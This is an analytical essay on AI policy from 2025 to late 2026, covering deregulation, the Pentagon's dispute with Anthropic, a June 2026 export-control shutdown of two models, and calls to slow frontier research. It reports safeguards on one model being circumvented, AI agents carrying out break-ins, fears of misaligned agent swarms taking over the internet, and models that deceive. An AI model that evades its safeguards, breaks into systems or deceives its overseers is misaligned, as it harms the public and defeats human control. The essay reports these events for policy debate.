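The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations that had no legal force of their own. The plan called for agencies to remove rules that held AI back, consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money, and give frontier models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. It also called for research into making AI easier to understand and control, and for tests of whether models could help people build weapons.

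In November 2025, after removing AI rules, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. He ordered the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to connect its supercomputers with federal scientific data, use them to train new models and build AI agents that could test hypotheses. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. The order placed no duties on private AI laboratories, but it made the state a larger producer of AI research, with a stake in the results.

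The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, less than a month before most of the rules were due to start. The rules for uses such as welfare, policing and border control now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The official reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new law kept the August 2030 deadline for public authorities to bring their older high-risk systems into line.

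In the amendment, European governments gave themselves and their suppliers more time to comply with rules about the use of AI. They did not postpone the duties of frontier laboratories, because the start date for general-purpose models stayed the same. They also added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but a recital explains that the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" involved.

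The changes of 2025 removed a reporting requirement, postponed limits on the use of AI and eased a limit on China's access to chips. Neither the United States nor Europe had a ban on AI research to repeal.

### California and New York go the other way

Two American states passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Pistillo points out that the law explicitly covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the AI Act does not mention. California therefore requires companies to examine the dangers of automated AI research, but does not require them to stop that research.

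New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that clause away. Even that version would have restricted only the release of models, not their training.

Trump complained in his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that state AI laws burden start-ups, force "ideological bias" into models and reach beyond state borders. He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Congress was still debating federal bills in December 2026.

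### How much governments were using AI by the end of 2025

The US Government Accountability Office counted 571 AI projects at eleven federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Projects using generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a site offering a commercial chatbot to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, and a memo in January 2026 pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Canada's first public register of government AI, from November 2025, lists more than 400 systems, some still in development, at 42 institutions.

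In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If their estimates were right, they saved about 8,700 hours a day in total, the work of roughly 1,170 full-time staff, or 6% of the group. A government that lost the assistant would have to replace that work or do without it. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant, it found no good evidence that people had become more productive.

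These counts cover projects ranging from trial chatbots to systems that help decide who gets a benefit. They suggest that by the end of 2025 civilian ministries had adopted AI widely but could still have managed without it. This makes it harder to attribute the generous research exemptions to the needs of public offices. Military rivalry and hopes of economic growth had more to do with them.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

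Supporters of the 2025 turn to deregulation defended it largely on national security grounds. Vice President J. D. Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI told the White House that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor who teaches in China, accepts that AI raises real security problems but questions whether fewer rules would solve them. The paper calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

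One argument is that moving fast gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. At that rate, the gap would have closed within another four months, but in December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The lead has lasted longer than Abiri's figures implied, but it is still short.

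Another claim is that rules slow innovation. Abiri disputes this, citing companies that say clear rules help them plan and arguing that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Most of the research supporting this argument concerns pollution and may not apply to AI. Investment has also gone overwhelmingly to American companies, which face fewer rules than European ones, though they were ahead before the rules diverged. Abiri's argument is stronger against the repeal of Biden's order. Reporting a training run, as the order required, costs a company with a billion-dollar budget very little, so ending the requirement cannot have sped up development much.

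Abiri rejects the last assumption, that racing ahead makes a country more secure, and expects the race to make every country less safe, including the leader. Abiri expects deregulation to help hostile states spread propaganda and break into computers in the near term, to put biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and eventually to rush governments into using AI they cannot control.

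Defenders of the 2025 turn can answer this with Abiri's own evidence. If capabilities spread between countries within months, American rules can affect who gets a dangerous capability first but cannot keep it out of the world, and it is better for the first to get it to be a government that will use the time to strengthen its defences. The defenders can add that they kept the protections that matter most for security, since the action plan supported tests for weapons risks and the chip controls survived in weaker form. A few months could also matter far more than before if AI speeds up its own development.

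The two sides disagree most about what a government can do with a short lead. A few months may be enough to find and repair flaws in important software before a rival's model can exploit them. The same lead would warn a government about a new germ but would not give it enough time to protect the population, since even the unusually fast COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first approval in Western countries. The case for racing is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology.

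## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June 2026 shutdown order

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI, mainly those it had inherited from President Biden. Early in 2026 it opposed limits that Anthropic had written into a contract, which barred the armed forces from using its model Claude for two purposes. Anthropic would not allow those uses, so the government set out to remove the company from defence work, while US troops kept using Claude in a war. In June a separate government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

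### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memo to the Department of War (2026), the administration's second name for the Department of Defense, launched seven projects. One was to build AI agents that help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another was to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

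Hegseth wanted troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a main condition of future purchases. Officials could still follow this rule during a freeze on research, because the newest model would stay the newest, but the rule makes sense only if rivals keep improving their models. Hegseth did describe military AI as a race to be won through speed, and he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment".

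The memo gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models without supplier restrictions on lawful military work, but Anthropic's contract had such restrictions.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic put Claude on the government's classified networks in 2024, before any other frontier AI company had deployed a model there. In July 2025, it and three other companies each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had cleared for classified work.

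Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026) explained the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Officials can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital but that current models were too unreliable for them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

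In early January American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon's alarm began when Anthropic then asked Palantir, the contractor that runs the military's main AI platform, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wondered what would happen if the software refused to work in the middle of the next raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which Michael recalled telling Hegseth and said the department's leaders then realised how much they depended on one company "without another alternative".

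The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on use. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad categories of use and left operational decisions to the military. The Pentagon had a fair point, since voters can't remove a software company as they can a government. Its promise to stay within the law was less reassuring on surveillance, because Anthropic objected that the law allowed too much of it.

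Officials threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind President Biden's reporting rule, to make the company drop its conditions. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are less contradictory than they look, because a supplier can endanger troops by withdrawing a product only if the troops rely on it. But expelling Anthropic was an odd response to the fear of losing Claude, since it guaranteed that loss, though it let the Pentagon choose when.

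On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A government lawyer later told a judge that he knew of no law allowing such a broad ban.

### Claude in the Iran war

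The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, the Palantir platform that grew out of the 2017 Pentagon project. Analysts use it to go through satellite images and drone video. Claude and other language models then helped pick out possible targets and write one-page reports for commanders. A week into the war, Ma reported that the military was still using Anthropic's models and that AI was helping it identify potential targets rapidly.

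Amodei had offered to keep supplying the military at a nominal price until it had changed suppliers, which took a long time. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven contained many prompts and workflows its builders had made with Claude. Heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that officials said in March they would need more than a month to replace Claude. In July the Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to remove every Anthropic product, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

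Reports disagree about the last stage of the removal. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* quoted Michael as saying that the department had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software, and reported that Maven had already moved to other models. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for intelligence and to support operations against Iran a week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relayed their account. The department missed its six-month deadline by more than a month.

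An engineer can connect a different model to a platform fairly quickly, but its users have to learn how the new one fails, and the most experienced users had the most to relearn. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. In his memo, Hegseth had ordered contractors to build AI systems from parts that could be swapped at commercial speed, and the military's best-known AI system fell well short of that requirement.

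Still, the Pentagon managed the change during a war. By 1 May it had agreements with eight other technology companies for classified work, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said, "I want all of them", because the department needed redundancy. It became less dependent on Anthropic by buying from other companies, so its dependence on AI as a whole probably grew. Nobody outside the government can say how much worse Maven would have worked without Claude. Part of the delay may also be due to ordinary bureaucracy and a court ruling in March that blocked some of the bans.

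Some military staff also seem to have wanted Anthropic's later research. The BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Anthropic first gave selected partners access to a Mythos model in April, after Hegseth had applied the label. By June the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

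### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin remarked at an early hearing that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it could stop using Claude. She suspended the broader bans on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

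The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the label while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The government's need for AI therefore counted in its favour, even though it was using that need to justify removing an AI supplier.

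On 25 September the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The 2018 law in the Washington case did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did. The law in the California case does require a bad motive, and neither court found one.

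The Washington court also accepted that Anthropic could manipulate the software, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the special government version of Claude once it was in use, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every company that trains its own models could do the same. Hegseth's 30-day rule requires the military to keep installing new models, so it has to trust the developer again each time.

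Seventeen former national security officials, from both Republican and Democratic administrations, asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced the label first and found reasons for it afterwards, and warned that companies would stop writing safeguards if the Pentagon could apply such a label over any safeguard it disliked. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

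The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while the California ruling lets those contractors use Claude for other customers.

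### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only a few trusted partners working on computer security received Mythos. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and officials spent about 24 hours deciding what to do.

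At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that day. Its older models stayed available.

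Lawyers soon doubted that the government had the power to issue the order. It rested on a 2018 export law and on "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the answer may travel abroad, but the software does not. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites a Harvard Law Review analysis of this difficulty. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted. A month later Rasser still considered the question unsettled.

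On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI was holding back the public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote the same day that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on procedures for its current and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiation also ended the restriction on OpenAI within weeks. They call this "presidential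 regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman. It is less open and less stable than a statute.

### The government left research alone

The Pentagon fought a supplier's limit on use. The label also limited use, because it stopped contractors from putting Claude into defence work. The June order and the request to OpenAI limited access. Officials did not cap the size of a training run or forbid a line of research in any of these disputes.

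They could still have slowed Anthropic's research by hurting its business. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that the company might struggle to develop new models if it lost enough customers or investors. But the Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.4% of the $47 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by May, up from $14 billion in February. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Hegseth announced the label.

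Washington briefly denied foreigners access to the models, then gained more access for itself in the June settlement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research on AI security.

The Cairo Review's essay expects this to go further. It describes a "soft nationalisation" in which AI laboratories stay in private hands but work like regulated strategic infrastructure. Governments would first demand reports and tests, then a say over releases and access to large training runs, and later their own secret projects inside the companies. The essay gives military dependence as one reason a state would demand guaranteed access and the power to overrule a company. A government that follows this path would gain the means to limit research but also an interest in continuing it.

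### Security, revenge or improvisation

Officials may have acted in June because they believed the danger was real. Amazon worked with Anthropic on computer security and had no obvious reason to invent its warning. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. However, Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including competitors', and found they could do what the report described. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it knew more.

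Others suspect retaliation. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media, and Judge Lin later found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking out. But her ruling was about the Pentagon's label, and the June order came from the Commerce Department. The request to OpenAI also counts against retaliation, because OpenAI had agreed in February to supply the military and still had to hold back its model. Hostility may have made officials quicker to believe the worst of Anthropic, but it may not have been why they acted.

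Rasser thinks the order was a failure whatever its motive, because the United States has no standard way to check a claim about a dangerous model or respond in proportion. When officials heard one company's allegation about another, their only tools were emergency export controls and private pressure. Rasser's account explains the worldwide shutdown better than the other two, since a licence rule about foreigners became a ban on everyone only because nobody had worked out beforehand how a company could comply. It does not explain why officials found the allegation convincing.

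Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money and staff, and protection from political and commercial pressure. The agency would test claims of danger by the same process for every developer, and allied countries could eventually recognise its findings. Critics would expect the companies or the president to capture it. Rasser answers that in June an unverified claim by one company already determined what the public could use, and that a well-designed agency could do better.

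American nuclear history supports the critics' worry. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting reactors and making them safe, and it often favoured promotion. An AI agency would answer to a government that wants every new model within 30 days, so it would need real independence, especially from the Pentagon. Even an independent agency would mainly improve how the government limits access to models. It would judge a model after it was built, and it could not stop a training run unless Congress gave it further powers.

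## Calls to slow AI research and the White House's answer, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", four weeks after the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow their own work. Most earlier limits on research applied to people who did not want them. The nearest precedent is from 1949, when the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission argued against developing a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it.

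### Who signed the letter and what they wanted

The signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* noted that OpenAI had revealed its agents' break-ins the week before.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, on which 867 people gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Fortune (2026) picked out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, thezvi noted, so their staff were not rebelling against them. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

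The signatories asked for monitoring tools that would let governments check on a slowdown if they ever agreed to one, but the request itself would not have slowed any training run. IFP identified three claims behind the request, which were that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to control the pace of research is a good response. It found the most evidence for the first. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, machines do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP was less sure that automation had made models improve any faster, because Epoch AI's tests still showed no speed-up in August.

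### Amodei's three essays

Amodei asked for a stronger limit each time he wrote. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers, one of them automated research that could speed up the other three, and that the government be able to block a model's release. The proposal would have limited access to models, but a company could have kept training ones it was not allowed to sell.

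On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow the improvement of the models themselves. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. His second was that the July break-ins had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

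Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous systems. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps: each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and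 Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, report serious incidents, and give outside evaluators access to test their models. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the law would let the government block "internal frontier training" as well as sales, under a fixed procedure that would prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Companies could not move on to more capable models until their current ones were safe and secure enough. The law would also impose a waiting period before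 a much stronger model could help build its successor.

The power to block training and the safety thresholds are clearly limits on research. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### How a waiting period would slow automated research

Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would use the time to study the model. During the wait, the company could sell the model and continue its research with older ones. The rule would govern how a company may use a finished product, but its purpose is to slow research.

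Suppose a laboratory has just finished a model that doubles the speed of its research, so the next model takes 90 days instead of 180. If every later model also doubles the speed, the following ones take 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, and the laboratory finishes five more models in 174 days. Now suppose it must wait 60 days after finishing a model before using it for research. It does a third of the work on the next model at the old speed during the wait and the rest in another 60 days. It finishes that model on day 120 instead of day 90, and the fifth on day 293 instead of day 174. With a 90-day wait it finishes the fifth on day 338, and with a 14-day wait on day 208.

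Five waits of 60 days total 300 days but delay the fifth model by only 118 days, because the older models keep working during the waits. The gaps between models still shrink from 120 days to about 23, so the rule slows the acceleration without stopping it. The example leaves out chip shortages and the fixed time a training run takes, both of which would slow the laboratory with or without a wait.

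Anthropic has begun with the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and what Amodei himself recommends to competition and pressure from investors. Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and by the arithmetic above the real delay would be shorter.

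Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its wait, so the newest model can look for weaknesses in the company's defences on its first day. The exemption is sensible, but the exempt work is hard to separate from other research, as offensive and defensive research on germs was for Nixon's officials in 1969. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

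The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Sceptics suspect that Anthropic was behind schedule and presented the delay as caution. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that the company's share prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it attributed to protecting its models from theft. Anthropic had therefore given this explanation before the November essay, though it did not mention slowing the industry in it. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

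### Trump and Sacks reply

Trump answered the September essay within a day. At his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never come about. On social media he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

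Economists have a standard answer to Trump's question, which is that industries commonly obtain regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites George Stigler, who argued this half a century ago. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" the same day, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out newer rivals. He also suggested that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

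Sacks told the companies that they could slow down without "anyone else's permission". One company can do that alone, as Anthropic has since done, but it is much less clear that several can do it together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei had asked for a waiver from that law, and Sacks offered encouragement but no waiver. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others and leaves the public exposed to whichever company is least careful, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting a law.

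Sacks also expected official testing to be slow. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints remarks from August in which he compared a proposed testing body to the queue at a driving-licence office and pointed out that American regulators take years to approve drugs and aircraft. He said China would win. The voluntary scheme of June gives officials at most 30 days with a model, so testing need not take years, but an agency without enough experts could easily cause the kind of delays Sacks described.

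The charge of regulatory capture has some force. Anthropic was doing better than its rivals when Amodei proposed to slow them all, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the likely winner of a race should not be trusted to set its speed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. But the November rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, so they would burden a company trying to join the leaders but not an ordinary start-up. Arguments about motives also cannot settle whether the danger is real, and Karpf, who wants Amodei to have less power, thinks the industry's unregulated race is the worst way to develop AI.

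Like Truman in 1950, Trump argued from rivalry, but he also denied the danger. His position leaves less room for bargaining. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which each side weighs the winner's advantage against the harm from losing control. As the expected advantage grows, there are fewer situations in which either side would agree to stop, and there are hardly any if the winner takes everything, as Trump said.

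### The accord of 29 September

Sixteen days later, on 29 September, Trump received technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six of them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as the signatories. Nadella and the heads of Palantir and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

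The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and will make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor will check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

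The promises cover models "during training and deployment", so they apply earlier in development than the June scheme for finished models. But the accord does not limit research, since nobody promised to delay a training run, cap its size or keep a new model from being used to develop the next one. A company that finds a fault has to correct it, and might postpone a run to do so, but it decides for itself when the fault is fixed. The European code of practice goes a little further, because its signatories promise to stop development if they judge the risks unacceptable.

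Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no official auditor and sets no common method of testing, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei signed the accord, and two months later wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

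On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. A Super Intelligence task force followed in October, with a 120-day deadline in early 2027. Its members met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for carrying out the accord (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 minimum standards for these controls should be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have held the first meetings of their board committees.

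These dates apply to supervision and don't limit the pace of research. Even Anthropic, the company that most wants to slow down, may start pretraining its next model in January, which could be before the minimum standards take effect.

### Would slowing research slow the spread of AI?

The White House treats a slowdown as a loss of AI's benefits. IFP argues that its if-then rule would free chips and engineers from the riskiest research, which could then help spread existing AI faster.

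The pensions ministry shows when this works. Suppose AI saves it $400 million a year in half its offices, and equipping the rest would add another $400 million. At the present pace that would take eight years, while better models would raise the annual saving by $40 million each year. Now suppose that pacing halves the yearly gain from better models to $20 million, but cheaper computing and more engineers let the ministry equip its offices in four years. In the fourth year it would save $880 million instead of $760 million. It would still be ahead in the fifth year but behind in the sixth, when it would save $920 million instead of $940 million. A ministry that already had AI in every office would save less under pacing from the first year.

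IFP's argument is therefore strong for a government that depends mostly on existing models and has been slow to adopt them, as most civilian ministries were at the end of 2025. It weakens as the government finishes adopting them, because further savings then have to come from better models. It also requires the freed chips to reach users, which OpenAI's did not in August. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. That serves IFP's other aim of making further automation safer, but it does not increase the use of AI in offices. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, so its customers have to wait too.

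The argument applies poorly to armed forces. Hegseth's 30-day rule rests on the assumption that rivals will soon have something similar. More copies of last year's model help a general little if an enemy has this year's. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example above, 60-day waits delayed the laboratory by 118 days over five models. That would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead if Chinese laboratories did not slow down as well. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and stronger defences against theft.

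IFP has the same concern. Seven of its 23 recommendations are meant to lengthen the American lead, for example by supplying more electricity and making data centres easier to build. Six concern verification, for example through a data centre built so that outsiders can check everything it does. None of the 23 would slow American research now. IFP chose measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small, and wants experts to set the thresholds at which pacing would begin. That makes the recommendations easier for a government that depends on AI to accept, but officials could adopt all of them and still have to decide, perhaps within months, whether to limit research. IFP asks how long policymakers would have if progress remained exponential.

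Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would rather not wait for a threshold. They have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would give companies less room to argue about speed, but someone would still have to judge whether a system would be that powerful before it was built.

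### Checking the speed of research

Amodei cites the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles as a model for a speed limit on AI research. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies could get round limits on the chips or data used in research.

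Evaluators inside a company could monitor a waiting period better than a satellite could, because they could read the records of which model worked on which task. Those records are most of what anyone would need to enforce it. The difficulty, as in the arms inspections that Coe and Vaynman studied, is secrecy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect.

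In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. This is the best evidence so far that the acceleration the signatories feared in July has begun. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so officials who wanted to base a limit on the finding could not check it from the published report.

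## Growth, markets and Congress after the November 2026 elections

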